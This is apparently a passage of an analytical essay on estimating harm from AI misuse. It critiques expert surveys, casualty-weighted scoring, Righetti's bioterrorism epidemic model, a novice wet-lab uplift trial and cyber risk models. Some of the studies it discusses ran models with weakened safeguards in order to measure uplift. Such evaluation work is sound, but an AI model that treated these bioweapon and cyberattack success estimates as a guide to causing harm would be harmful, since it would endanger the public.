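*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the 2026 survey of 272 experts, used an ordinal scale for 24 risks as different as discrimination and weapons. It was a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasoning and can then revise their answers. The survey ran for three rounds in late 2025. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters.

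Experts gave their probabilities by dividing 100 points among the five levels. The scale covers ten kinds of harm, including damage to democracy and loss of privacy. MIT FutureTech published the definitions, of which these are two:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---:|
| 1, negligible | None to minor injuries | Under $10,000 |
| 2, minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
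| 3, substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| 4, severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| 5, catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more |

If a risk could cause several kinds of harm, the highest level applied. The scale therefore implies dollar values for deaths, though nobody chose them as such. The threshold for level 5 equates 1 million deaths with $100 billion, or $100,000 per death, which is a hundredth of the usual $10 million value of a statistical life. At the top of level 4, the implied value is only $10,000 per death. At the usual value, a $100 billion loss is equivalent to 10,000 deaths, which would be rated only "severe" on the scale for physical harm. According to the study, its levels may not match across kinds of harm, and permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100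 million deaths than to 1 million.

The next table shows the five risks with the highest average severity if governments and companies take no additional measures.

| Risk | Average severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% |
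| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% |

Dangerous capabilities and false information have almost identical average scores, but the chance of catastrophe is two-thirds higher for dangerous capabilities. The margins of error overlap, however. The averages also understate the effect of precautions. When experts assumed cost-effective measures against AI risks, average severity fell by about half a point or less, while the chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities fell from 21.5% to 12%. Even with these measures, the chance of catastrophe stayed above 10% for five risks and above 5% for all 24.

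### Small probabilities in five boxes

The form of the question may partly explain the result for all 24 risks. An expert who answers in whole percentage points can't express a probability between zero and 1%. Someone who thinks a catastrophe has a 1 in 10,000 chance has to enter either zero or 1%, which is a hundred times too high.

People who divide probability among categories also tend to make the shares too equal, a bias known as partition dependence. With five categories, an equal share is 20%. If an expert's answer were three-quarters belief and one-quarter even split, the top category would receive at least 5%, even if the expert thought a catastrophe impossible. Researchers could measure this effect by giving some experts a version with the top category split in two. If the bias is strong, those experts would assign a higher total probability to more than a million deaths.

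The published probabilities are also averages across experts, which a minority can raise considerably. If a quarter of a panel answers 20% and the rest answer zero, the average is 5%. Averaging is a legitimate way to combine opinions, but an average above 5% does not show that most experts put the probability above 5%. The study's experts disagreed most sharply about the probability of catastrophic outcomes.

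Forecasting tournaments have produced much lower probabilities, between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030, but for a catastrophe that kills about 800 million people. If the 21% for weapons and cyberattacks referred only to events with more than 1 million deaths, a power law with α = 0.5 would put the chance of 800 million deaths at 0.7%, and one with α = 1 would put it at 0.03%. The different thresholds could therefore explain most of the gap. But the Delphi study also counts a $100 billion loss with no deaths as a catastrophe, so its probabilities can't be converted into expected deaths.

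Taken literally, a chance of at least 10% for 18 of the risks and 5% for the other six would make at least one catastrophe by 2030 about 89% likely if the risks were independent. The researchers did not estimate this combined probability, and they expect the risks to be correlated. They describe their figures as expert beliefs rather than calibrated frequencies. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the same team, nevertheless states that most risk frameworks would consider a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years "intolerable". The figures are not accurate enough for that comparison. They are better evidence of which risks worry experts most than of how likely a catastrophe is.

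### MOCET and casualties from past attacks

Kim and Potluri (2025), in *Monte Carlo Expected Threat (MOCET) Scoring*, weight a model's dangerous answers by actual casualties instead of severity levels. They collect instructions from a model, estimate each step's chance of success from accuracy on the most similar items in existing test data, and multiply these chances together. They then multiply the result by the average number of casualties in past events with the same weapon. For an annual figure, they assume 30 attempts, the number of mass murders in 2017.

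The researchers tested a small open model with weakened safeguards. For a chemical weapon, an estimated success rate of 0.82% and an average of 2,315 casualties per event gave 19 expected casualties per attempt, or 568 a year. For a biological weapon, a success rate of 1.18% and an average of 49.6 casualties gave 0.6 per attempt, or 17.5 a year. The chemical weapon's expected harm is 32 times higher despite its lower success rate, because its severity weight, the average number of casualties per event, is 47 times larger. These weights are averages of only five and six events. Casualties include injuries, and counting only deaths would reduce the chemical weapon's annual figure from 568 to about 92.

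The largest omission from the weights is the harm from epidemics, as none of the weapons in the calculation spreads from person to person. A longer record would not fix this. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) cites a database of 89 biological plots, of which 23 led to an attack. Four caused at least 10 casualties and none caused 100. Any average from that record would be tiny compared with Righetti's 2.5 million deaths per epidemic.

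The success rates are uncertain too. Two reviewers with doctoral-level training put the biological weapon's chance of success at 16.5%, 14 times the calculated value. Kim and Potluri estimate that a 10% deviation in the steps' probabilities changes the score by only about 1%, but that applies when the probabilities vary around a correct average. If every step's probability is 10% too high, the errors multiply, and the score for 20 steps is 6.7 times the correct value.

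Kim and Potluri describe their scores as order-of-magnitude estimates that are still reliable for assessing safety measures. That claim is reasonable when a developer compares one weapon's scores before and after a safeguard, because the weight cancels out. But when a developer uses the scores to decide which weapon deserves more attention, the weights largely determine the answer.

### Cheap threats and costly ones

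In *Expected Harm*, Chen, Tam and colleagues (2026) criticise safety tests that look only at severity. Their metric multiplies the severity of a harmful request, rated from 1 to 5, by the likelihood that someone would carry it out. They also rate the cost of carrying out the request on five levels, and assume that likelihood falls as cost rises. They found that models refuse high-cost, unlikely threats more consistently than low-cost, likely ones, although low-cost threats make up most of the harmful requests that people actually make. They call this "inverse risk calibration" and consider it a flaw.

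How the metric ranks threats depends on the severity weights. On a scale from 1 to 5, a level 5 threat counts as 2.5 times as bad as a level 2 threat, so the metric ranks it lower if it is less than 40% as likely. If the levels stand for the death tolls in the earlier example, the level 5 threat is a million times as bad, and its expected harm is larger unless it is less than a millionth as likely.

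The tail exponent, α, gives a more general test. Suppose each level is a hundred times as severe as the one below. Under a power law, events at each level are 100^α times rarer than at the level below. At α = 1.4, roughly the value for terrorism as a whole, they are about 630 times rarer, so each level contributes about a sixth as much expected harm as the one below. In that case, Chen and colleagues are right to worry more about common threats. At α = 1, every level contributes the same. At α = 0.5, events are only ten times rarer at each level, so each level contributes ten times as much expected harm as the one below. The models' pattern of refusals is then closer to the one that expected harm would justify.

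Chen and colleagues are still right that likelihood matters. If two threats are equally severe but one is far easier to carry out, that one deserves more attention, and a model's refusal prevents little harm if the attacker would have failed anyway. But cost alone is a poor measure of likelihood, because a sum that deters a fraudster may be trivial for a state. AI help can also lower the cost, so the threat a model adds most to may be one that looks too expensive to worry about.

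### Whether the millionth death counts as much as the first

Expected deaths weight every death equally. An analyst could instead give N deaths a weight of N^β. If β is above 1, each death counts for more in a larger catastrophe. The table applies several weights to the two risks from the earlier example.

| Weight of N deaths | Risk A: 10,000 deaths for certain | Risk B: 1% chance of 100 million, otherwise 1 | B relative to A |
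|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Level from 1 to 5 | 3 | 1.04 | 0.35 |
| Square root of N | 100 | 101 | 1 |
| N | 10,000 | 1 million | 100 |
| N^1.2 | 63,000 | 40 million | 630 |

One argument for giving deaths in a catastrophe extra weight is that a catastrophe does damage that a death count leaves out. When many people die at once, hospitals, food supplies and governments can fail, which harms the survivors and may kill more of them. This is a good reason to include those consequences in the severity estimate, but an analyst who also raises the weight of each death would count the same harm twice.

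Extinction is different because it also prevents all future generations from existing. Jones allows for this by adding a separate term for their welfare to the value of present lives, and notes that choosing the term's size raises complicated philosophical issues. The loss of future generations supports a jump in the weight at extinction, or at a collapse from which humanity never recovers, but not a gradual increase from the first death to the millionth, since humanity would survive the loss of a million people.

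The case for weighting all deaths equally is that dying is no worse for a person when others die at the same time. Giving extra weight to deaths in larger events can also lead to more deaths. Suppose a developer can afford only one of two safeguards. The first prevents 1,000 separate deaths a year, and the second removes a 1 in 10,000 annual chance of a million deaths, which is 100 expected deaths a year. If an event that kills N people is given a weight of N^1.2, the first safeguard scores 1,000 and the second about 1,600. The developer would choose the second, and 900 more people would die each year on average than if it had chosen the first.

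Giving extra weight to severe outcomes also makes the estimate less reliable. If deaths follow a power law with exponent α, and weighted harm is deaths raised to the power β, then weighted harm follows a power law with exponent α/β. At α = 1.1 and β = 1.2 that exponent is 0.92, so the mean would be infinite without a ceiling on deaths. A developer who wants to be extra cautious about catastrophes could instead report expected deaths, weighting each death equally, and state the extra caution separately so that others can see how much the conclusion depends on it.

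Even equal weights can justify expensive precautions. Jones's main calculation gives no weight to future generations and assumes a 1% risk of extinction from AI, half of which spending could remove. The optimal spending is still 15.8% of national output per year for a decade. The same reasoning applies to smaller catastrophes. If preventing a death is worth $10 million, a safeguard that costs $100 million a year pays for itself by preventing ten expected deaths a year. For an epidemic that would kill 2.5 million people, this means lowering the annual probability by 4 in a million. *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes* argues on similar grounds that risk estimates need not be perfectly accurate, because it is often enough to know that the risk exceeds some low value.

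## A full calculation and where its uncertainty lies

Righetti's model of epidemics started by individuals and very small groups has six factors:

> expected deaths per year = people × laboratory success × operational success × attempt rate × chance of an epidemic × deaths per epidemic

Righetti multiplies the first four factors separately for three groups of people, adds the results, and multiplies the sum by the last two. Righetti draws on past plots and other kinds of violence for the attempt rates, and on natural epidemics for the death toll.

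### From people to expected deaths

Laboratory success is the share of a group who could make a known virus about as complex as influenza before they gave up, if they had a working laboratory and nobody interfered. The experts Righetti interviewed disagreed widely. Some thought even a biologist with a doctorate would struggle outside their own specialty, while others thought most novices could manage with online courses. A panel of 12 experts gave novices a 0–5% chance and highly skilled people 55–75%. Righetti's own survey, adjusted for how soon most people give up, implied about 1% for science and engineering graduates and 11% for biologists with doctorates. Estimates based on error rates in other technical work, such as surgery, were 0.02% and 13% for the same two groups. He settled on 1% and 20%.

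Operational success is the share of those people who would also overcome everything a laboratory test leaves out, such as obtaining materials and avoiding detection. In one database, 10 of the 48 individuals (21%) who sought a biological weapon obtained one. Righetti also modeled operational success as overcoming four separate obstacles, each with a 30% failure rate, which gives 24%. He estimates operational success at 65% for biologists and 26% for everyone else.

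The summary tables label this row as the share who "would still be caught", which reverses its meaning. If the label were right, the calculation would give more than 200,000 people who could carry out an attack, but Righetti reports 89,000. Treating the values as success rates gives 98,000, which is close to the reported figure.

Righetti estimates the chance that a release becomes an epidemic by multiplying a 40% chance that a suitable known virus exists, a 50% chance that the attacker picks it, and an 80% chance that it then spreads. The product is 16%, which he rounds up to 20%.

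The next table shows the values for the first four factors, with an arrow where AI help changes them.

| | Biologists with doctorates | Science and engineering graduates | Others |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| People | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Laboratory success | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.05% → 1% |
| Operational success | 65% | 26% | 26% |
| Attempts per million per year | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
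| Chance of an attack per year | 0.59% → 1.2% | 0.16% → 3.4% | 0.03% → 1.0% |

The three groups together have a 0.77% chance of an attack per year at baseline and 5.6% with AI help. Multiplying by 20% gives the chance of an epidemic, which is 0.15% at baseline and 1.1% with AI help. Righetti's simulations, which vary all the factors at once, produce nearly the same figures: 0.15% at baseline (with a 90% interval from 0.02% to 1.4%) and 1.05% with AI help (from 0.15% to 12.75%).

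At baseline, biologists make up less than 0.1% of the people in the model but about three-quarters of the risk. With AI help, graduates account for about 60% of the risk, because there are so many of them and their laboratory success rises elevenfold.

An inconsistency in the study also affects the result. According to the text, Righetti raised operational success for novices to 50%, but the tables use 26%. At 50%, the yearly chance of an epidemic with AI help would be 2.0% instead of 1.1%.

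### What the AI scenario assumes

The AI scenario starts from two hypothetical test results. In a laboratory trial, AI increases the share of graduates who can make an influenza virus within three months by 10 percentage points. In a planning test, graduates write attack plans with AI, and judges score the plans 7 out of 9. Teams with only the internet scored 3.5 in an earlier study.

Righetti then assumes that AI would also help biologists and people without a science degree with laboratory work, and that more people would try. Neither test would check these assumptions. The table adds them one at a time.

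| Change | Yearly chance of an epidemic |
|---|---:|
| Baseline | 0.15% |
| Graduates' laboratory success rises from 1% to 11% | 0.47% |
| Biologists' laboratory success rises from 20% to 40% | 0.58% |
| Others' laboratory success rises from 0.05% to 1% | 0.68% |
| Attempt rates double for graduates and others | 1.13% |

The trial result alone would raise the probability to 0.47%, and the other assumptions alone would raise it to 0.50%. Each accounts for about a third of the total increase. The remaining third comes from combining them, because a higher attempt rate raises the probability more when more people can succeed. A developer whose model produced this trial result would therefore have direct evidence for only part of the predicted harm.

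### The median and the mean

Righetti reports expected deaths of 2,000 a year at baseline and 14,000 with AI help. But the baseline inputs, a 0.15% chance of an epidemic and 2.5 million deaths if it occurs, multiply to 3,750 expected deaths.

The difference arises because 2,000 is a median. Righetti's simulation draws a value for each uncertain factor and multiplies them to get the expected deaths for that set of values. It does this 100,000 times. The median result is 2,000, according to the text accompanying one of his graphs, and 90% of results lie between 146 and 35,000. The product of 3,750 combines a median probability with what appears to be a mean death toll, so it is neither a median nor a mean.

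Expected harm requires the mean, which a reader can estimate from Righetti's interval by assuming that the simulated results are lognormal. If the 90% interval runs from a to b, then

> σ = ln(b/a) / 3.29
>
> mean = median × e^(σ²/2)

For the baseline, σ is 1.67 and the mean is about 8,000 deaths a year, roughly four times the median. The last column of the table lists the means this formula gives for Righetti's results and those of his eleven reviewers. These means are rough calculations from the published intervals, and Righetti's own headline figures are the medians.

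| Expected deaths per year | Median | 90% interval | Estimated mean |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Righetti, baseline | 2,000 | 146–35,000 | 8,000 |
| Righetti, with AI | 14,000 | 1,200–305,000 | 58,000 |
| Reviewers, baseline | 2,000 | 100–68,000 | 14,000 |
| Reviewers, with AI | 8,000 | 550–250,000 | 45,000 |

The reviewers agree with Righetti on the baseline median, but their wider interval makes their mean almost twice as high. Their greater uncertainty therefore raises expected harm.

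Using means instead of medians also changes the comparison with OpenAI's $100 billion threshold for severe harm. The reviewers' medians fell below the threshold, but their estimated means imply 31,000 additional deaths a year, or about $270 billion at Righetti's $8.75 million per death. Righetti's own estimates imply an increase of about 50,000 deaths, or $440 billion, using means, compared with 12,000 deaths using medians. Means are also the right figures to subtract, because the difference between two medians is generally not the median of the differences.

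About half of the baseline mean comes from the 5% of simulated results above 35,000 deaths a year, while the lower half of the results contributes only about 5%. The expected harm therefore depends mostly on how plausible the most pessimistic combinations of values are. Past experience does little to rule them out, because even at Righetti's upper limit of an 8% yearly chance of an attack, a decade would pass without one 43% of the time.

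The reviewers' estimates are a useful check on Righetti's, but they are not independent because the reviewers read a draft with his estimates and reasoning before giving their own. This may have drawn them towards his numbers. Some reviewers still gave 90% intervals that did not overlap with one another.

Group medians can also be inconsistent. Among the six subject experts, the median probability of an epidemic tripled with AI help, from 0.2% to 0.6%, but median expected deaths rose only from 5,000 to 7,000. This is possible because the median for each question can come from a different person. Righetti's summary on the website of GovAI, the research organisation that published the study, instead gives a rise from 0.1% to 0.6% and about 10,000 deaths a year. All of these figures are well within the stated uncertainty.

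### Which factors matter most

An analyst can see where the uncertainty comes from by moving one factor at a time from the bottom to the top of its 90% interval while keeping the others at their central values. In the next table, each change applies to all three groups at once. The starting point is the product of the central values, about 3,800 deaths a year.

| Factor | Expected deaths at its low and high values | High divided by low |
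|---|---:|---:|
| Attempt rate | 410–41,000 | 100 |
| Deaths per epidemic | 150–15,000 | 100 |
| Laboratory success | 820–11,000 | 13 |
| People | 1,200–9,600 | 8 |
| Chance of an epidemic | 1,900–7,700 | 4 |
| Operational success | 2,200–7,000 | 3 |

If the errors in the six factors are independent, the attempt rate and deaths per epidemic together account for about three-quarters of the variance in the logarithm of the result. Laboratory success accounts for about an eighth, so even a perfect laboratory trial would leave most of the uncertainty about total harm unresolved.

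The intervals are judgements, and Righetti's interval for deaths, which ends at 10 million, may be too narrow at the top. He compared several sources on epidemics and found that most implied averages between 1 million and 4.5 million deaths. Excluding epidemics with more than 100 million deaths lowered the averages to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million. In at least some of the sources, a few epidemics of that size therefore account for more than half of the average.

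Laboratory success matters more for estimating how much AI changes the risk. The chance of an epidemic and the deaths per epidemic do not affect the sevenfold increase in risk, but they determine whether that increase means hundreds or hundreds of thousands of additional deaths a year.

### When factors move together

Multiplying average success rates gives the right answer only if the rates are independent. Suppose half the people in a group have a 90% chance of success at both the laboratory and the operational stage, and the other half have a 10% chance at both. The average at each stage is 50%, so multiplying the averages gives 25%. The true share who succeed at both is 41%, because most of the people who get through the laboratory stage have a 90% chance at the operational stage.

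Several of Righetti's reviewers raised this point. He reflected it by raising his estimate of operational success by hand instead of adding a formal correlation to his calculation. AI complicates this adjustment because if an AI model helps less capable people through the laboratory stage, those who reach the next stage will be less skilled on average. Righetti assumes that AI help with planning roughly makes up for this, so he keeps operational success the same in his scenario.

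Ability and willingness to attack may also be related. Righetti varied graduates' laboratory success and attempt rate in further simulations:

- Raising laboratory success to 10% by itself gave fewer than 10,000 expected deaths a year.
- Raising the attempt rate to 1 per million by itself gave fewer than 33,000.
- Raising both gave more than 100,000.

An attempt rate of 1 per million is an extreme case, more than thirty times his central estimate, but the interaction occurs at any size.

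Correlated errors in the estimates also raise the mean. If the logarithms of two lognormal factors have standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ and correlation ρ, the mean of their product is e^(ρσ₁σ₂) times what it would be if they were independent. For graduates' laboratory success and attempt rate, the values of σ are about 1.1 and 1.4, so a correlation of 0.5 would multiply the mean by 2.2 without changing the median. The errors could be correlated because, if making a virus is easier than experts think, word of this would presumably encourage more attempts.

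### The laboratory trial

When Righetti published his model, he knew of no public trial that had measured how well non-experts perform this kind of laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) has since reported one. Righetti is one of the paper's two senior authors. The trial randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous biological questions. Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

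The main measure was whether participants completed three tasks that together represent producing a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as a stand-in. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, but its 95% interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI cutting the chance of success to about a quarter or more than doubling it.

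So few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the observed rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

Other measures were more favourable to AI. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing human cells, compared with 55% of the others, and the AI group finished about six days earlier. It also got further at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had completed the tasks, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparison, but it uses more of the data.

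In Righetti's scenario, AI raises graduates' chance of success from 1% to 11%. That multiplies it by 11, far above the trial's upper limit of 2.62. If AI instead multiplied the chance of success by 1.42 for everyone except the biologists, the yearly chance of an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to 0.17%. With a multiplier of 2.62, it would rise to 0.21%, compared with about 1% in Righetti's scenario.

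The baseline success rate in the trial was 6.6%, so an increase of 10 percentage points would mean a ratio of only 2.5, just inside the published interval for the ratio. A standard interval for the difference between the groups, calculated from the same counts, runs from about 10 points lower to 7 points higher. A gain of 10 points therefore looks unlikely for these models, but the trial doesn't quite exclude it.

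It is unclear which comparison is more relevant, because the trial's tasks were easier than the test Righetti describes. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to combine the tasks into one continuous project. This may be why 6.6% of them succeeded without AI, while Righetti puts the figure for graduates at 1%.

The trial was also short, with sessions totaling 156 hours, or about four weeks of full-time work. Righetti's survey suggests that 85% of successful graduates would need to be willing to work for at least six months. Over that longer period, AI that speeds up the early steps might matter more, or the remaining obstacles might still stop most people.

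In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues describe a survey of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts before the results were known. According to Hong and colleagues, the forecasters predicted a success rate of 12% without AI and 27% with it. They overestimated both how well the participants would do and how much AI would help them. This is a reason for caution about expert judgement, and Righetti's estimate of laboratory success relies partly on judgements of the same kind.

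Computer-based tests had also suggested a larger effect. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, notes that OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on questions about laboratory problems in their own specialties. The AI group in the trial had access to o3, but participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Manual skills may be easier to learn from a video than from text. Novices may also fail to ask the right questions or to recognise a wrong answer, and a test written by experts would not reveal these failures.

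AI helps novices much more when the work takes place on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) tested novices on eight sets of biological problems and found that those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The models alone often did better than the novices using them. These results suggest that AI could help more with planning than with laboratory work, although accuracy on test problems is different from success in a real project.

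The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (September 2026) cites the trial by Hong and colleagues for laboratory work and calls the evidence on uplift mixed. The trial is still useful evidence of how poorly success on written questions predicts success in the laboratory. It is weaker evidence about current models, which are more than a year newer, and Hong and colleagues caution against using their results as an estimate of the worst case.

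### Nine cyber risk models

Cyberattacks should be easier to model because they happen often. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) model nine kinds of attack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. Each model uses the four factors of their general method: the number of attackers, attempts per attacker, probability of success and damage per success. They divide each attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' tactics, and express the result as expected damage in dollars per year.

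The models link these factors to scores on two tests of hacking ability, Cybench and BountyBench. For one kind of attack, nine cybersecurity experts estimated how AI at each level of performance would change each factor, in two rounds with a discussion in between. To cover more attacks, Murray and colleagues also had language models play the part of experts, and one human expert checked their answers for implausible values. Simulations then combined the estimates.

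The AI systems available at the time increased expected damage in seven of the nine models. Systems that could solve every task in the two tests would increase it significantly further. No single factor was responsible across all nine models, and AI did not consistently help either weak or strong attackers more.

The estimates for the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage varied much more than those for the probability of success. An earlier pilot study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), helps explain why. Experts estimated the probability of success for a single step, in which a criminal group creates and deploys malware. They started from a baseline of 25% and raised it to 30–35% with the models available then, and to 40–65% with a model that could solve all the tasks in Cybench.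 Even perfect AI help could only multiply a 25% probability by four, but increases in the number of attackers and the damage they do have no such limit.

In Righetti's model, the attempt rate and the death toll are also far more uncertain than most of the success rates. Tests of AI models mainly provide evidence about success rates, where estimates already differ least.

The language models' probability estimates were close to the human experts', but the models often predicted much less uplift in the other factors. Their estimates were also more confident, especially about very capable AI. If the human experts were right, results based on the language models understate the expected damage and its uncertainty. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers yet, and present the comparisons between attacks and factors as a demonstration of the method.

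Still, cyber estimates are easier to base on data and to check than epidemic estimates. Victims, insurers and security companies see many attacks every year, so analysts can take the starting values from records. Murray and colleagues point out in their description of the method that if a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and yearly losses don't change, researchers will know that something is wrong with the model. In Righetti's scenarios, the chance of a decade without an epidemic is 98.5% at baseline and 90% with AI help, so a decade without one would be almost no evidence about which scenario is right.

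This advantage doesn't extend to the largest cyber losses. There are thousands of records of fraud and ransomware attacks on single companies, but few or no precedents for an attack that disables software used by much of the economy or cuts power to a large region for weeks. Such an attack could also cause losses at many companies at once, so the average loss per company in past attacks wouldn't be a reliable basis for estimating the total. If the tail is heavy, the average loss in even a long record of incidents could be well below the true mean.

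The elicitation method doesn't fill this gap. Murray and colleagues ask for a most likely value and a confidence interval for each factor, then fit a distribution to the answers. As with Righetti's death toll, these answers give little information about losses beyond the interval, so the mean depends on the choice of distribution. Murray and colleagues also chose nine attacks to represent the range of cyber risks, so a rare kind of attack that none of the nine includes adds nothing to the total, however much damage it could do.

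## Whether such small probabilities can be estimated

Righetti estimates a 0.15% yearly chance of an epidemic started by an individual or very small group without AI help, and nobody has ever observed such an epidemic. A probability that small can be estimated from records of past events, a model that multiplies better-known quantities, or expert judgement. Most estimates of misuse combine all three methods, and each method becomes less reliable as the probability falls.

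### Event-free years

The 3/n rule puts the upper bound on a yearly risk at about 3/n after n years without an event. Establishing that the risk is below 0.1% would therefore take about 3,000 such years. Fifty years would establish only that it is below about 6%, which is forty times Righetti's baseline and almost six times his estimate with AI help.

Past years without a catastrophe are also a reliable guide to future risk only if they resemble the years ahead. An insurer can learn the fire risk of a house by watching a million similar houses for one year. A pandemic affects everyone at once, so there is only one world to observe, and its laboratories, DNA suppliers and now AI models keep changing. If only the last five years are similar enough to the present to count, the upper limit on the yearly risk is 45%.

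### The chance that the argument is wrong

A model avoids the need for a long record, but its result holds only if the model is right. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turned this into a formula. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument behind the estimate is sound. Then

> P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

where P(X|A) means the probability of X if A is true. A risk report supplies only P(X|A). Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in a million, its argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening if it is. The first term is just under 1 in a million and the second is 10 in a million, so the total is 11 in a million. If the catastrophe then happened, the odds would be ten to one that the argument had been flawed.

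The weak point of the formula is P(X|not A), for which there is rarely any evidence. The next table varies this probability and keeps the other two numbers fixed.

| Chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed | Overall chance, per million |
|---:|---:|
| 10% | 101 |
| 1% | 11 |
| 0.1% | 2 |
| 0.01% | 1.1 |

Ord and colleagues cite evidence on how often arguments fail. One statistical model implies that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all papers received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the share with serious errors is probably higher. Hospital staff, who have strong reasons to be careful, get the dose wrong in about 1–2% of cases. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding and copying.

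An argument can fail in its theory, in the model that applies the theory to the case, or in the calculation. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old failed in its theory, because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay generates heat. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 understood the physics but left one reaction out of their model. They expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. They made this mistake even though they knew the stakes were high and worked in a field far more exact than the study of terrorism.

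Longer arguments have more steps that could be wrong. A safety analysis for a particle accelerator at Brookhaven, in the United States, put the yearly chance that it would produce a planet-destroying form of matter at less than 2 in a billion. The argument had about 30 steps. Ord and colleagues calculate that an error rate of 1 in 10,000 per step would give a 0.3% chance of at least one error, which is more than a million times the estimated risk. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in the analysis after the accelerator had run for five years. The analysis had treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, but observers can only exist on a planet that has survived. Their corrected estimate was even lower, at less than 1 in a trillion per year. A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion, which is a reason not to set P(X|not A), the probability of catastrophe if the argument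 is flawed, too high.

Ord and colleagues accept that extra uncertainty could just as well lower a moderate probability as raise it, but an estimate of one in a billion can rise far more than it can fall. They also answer the objection that the formula would rule out every action, because nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Without any plausible mechanism, they reply, not dropping the pencil is just as likely to destroy it, so the two risks cancel out. They also apply the formula to their own paper. Even if the paper had a 90% chance of being wrong, a reader who took it into account would raise an estimate of one in a billion to about one in 10 million.

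The formula matters much less for Righetti's estimate than for estimates of extinction. If his model has a 10% chance of being badly wrong, and the true yearly chance of an epidemic is then 1%, the overall chance rises from 0.15% to about 0.24%, well within his interval. Millett and Snyder-Beattie's extrapolation gave a 1.4 in a million chance per year of extinction from bioterrorism. If that figure also has a 10% chance of being badly wrong, and the true chance is then 1 in 10,000, the overall chance rises to 11 in a million, eight times their figure.

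A second argument helps only if it is independent of the first. Two independent arguments that each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed have a 1 in a million chance of both being flawed. Estimates of AI-enabled bioterrorism are rarely independent, because they rely on the same few plots, the same historical epidemics and often the same experts. Ord and colleagues also suggest checking a model's predictions for smaller and more common events. Righetti's model predicts a skilled attack about once in 130 years, which is too rare to check. It also predicts about 2.6 attempts a year, but the public record of attempts is too incomplete to test that figure well.

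### Laboratory accidents

A dispute over influenza research shows how far apart two models of the same kind can be. In 2014 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity specialist Thomas Inglesby estimated the chance that a high-containment laboratory working on enhanced influenza viruses would start a pandemic. They multiplied the rate at which laboratory workers had infected themselves by the chance that such an infection would spread, and arrived at 0.01% to 0.1% per laboratory per year. The virologist Ron Fouchier, whose laboratory did this kind of research, replied in 2015 with a similar calculation that gave less than one such event in 33 billion years, lower by a factor of at least three million. The analyst Lynn Klotz disputed Fouchier's calculation.

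Much of the gap comes from safeguards. Fouchier argued that general accident rates did not apply to his laboratory, which took many additional precautions. Six precautions that each reduce the risk tenfold together reduce it a millionfold if they fail independently. But if a tired worker who skips one tends to skip the others too, the reduction could be closer to tenfold.

The formula from *Probing the Improbable* makes Fouchier's estimate hard to accept at face value. Suppose his argument had only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and that if it was flawed, Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest figure was right. The yearly risk would then be about 1 in 10 million, more than 3,000 times what he calculated. This correction affects Lipsitch and Inglesby's range less because that range is so much higher, but it still depends on whether past infections, mostly with other pathogens, are a good guide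 to this research.

### What forecasters expect

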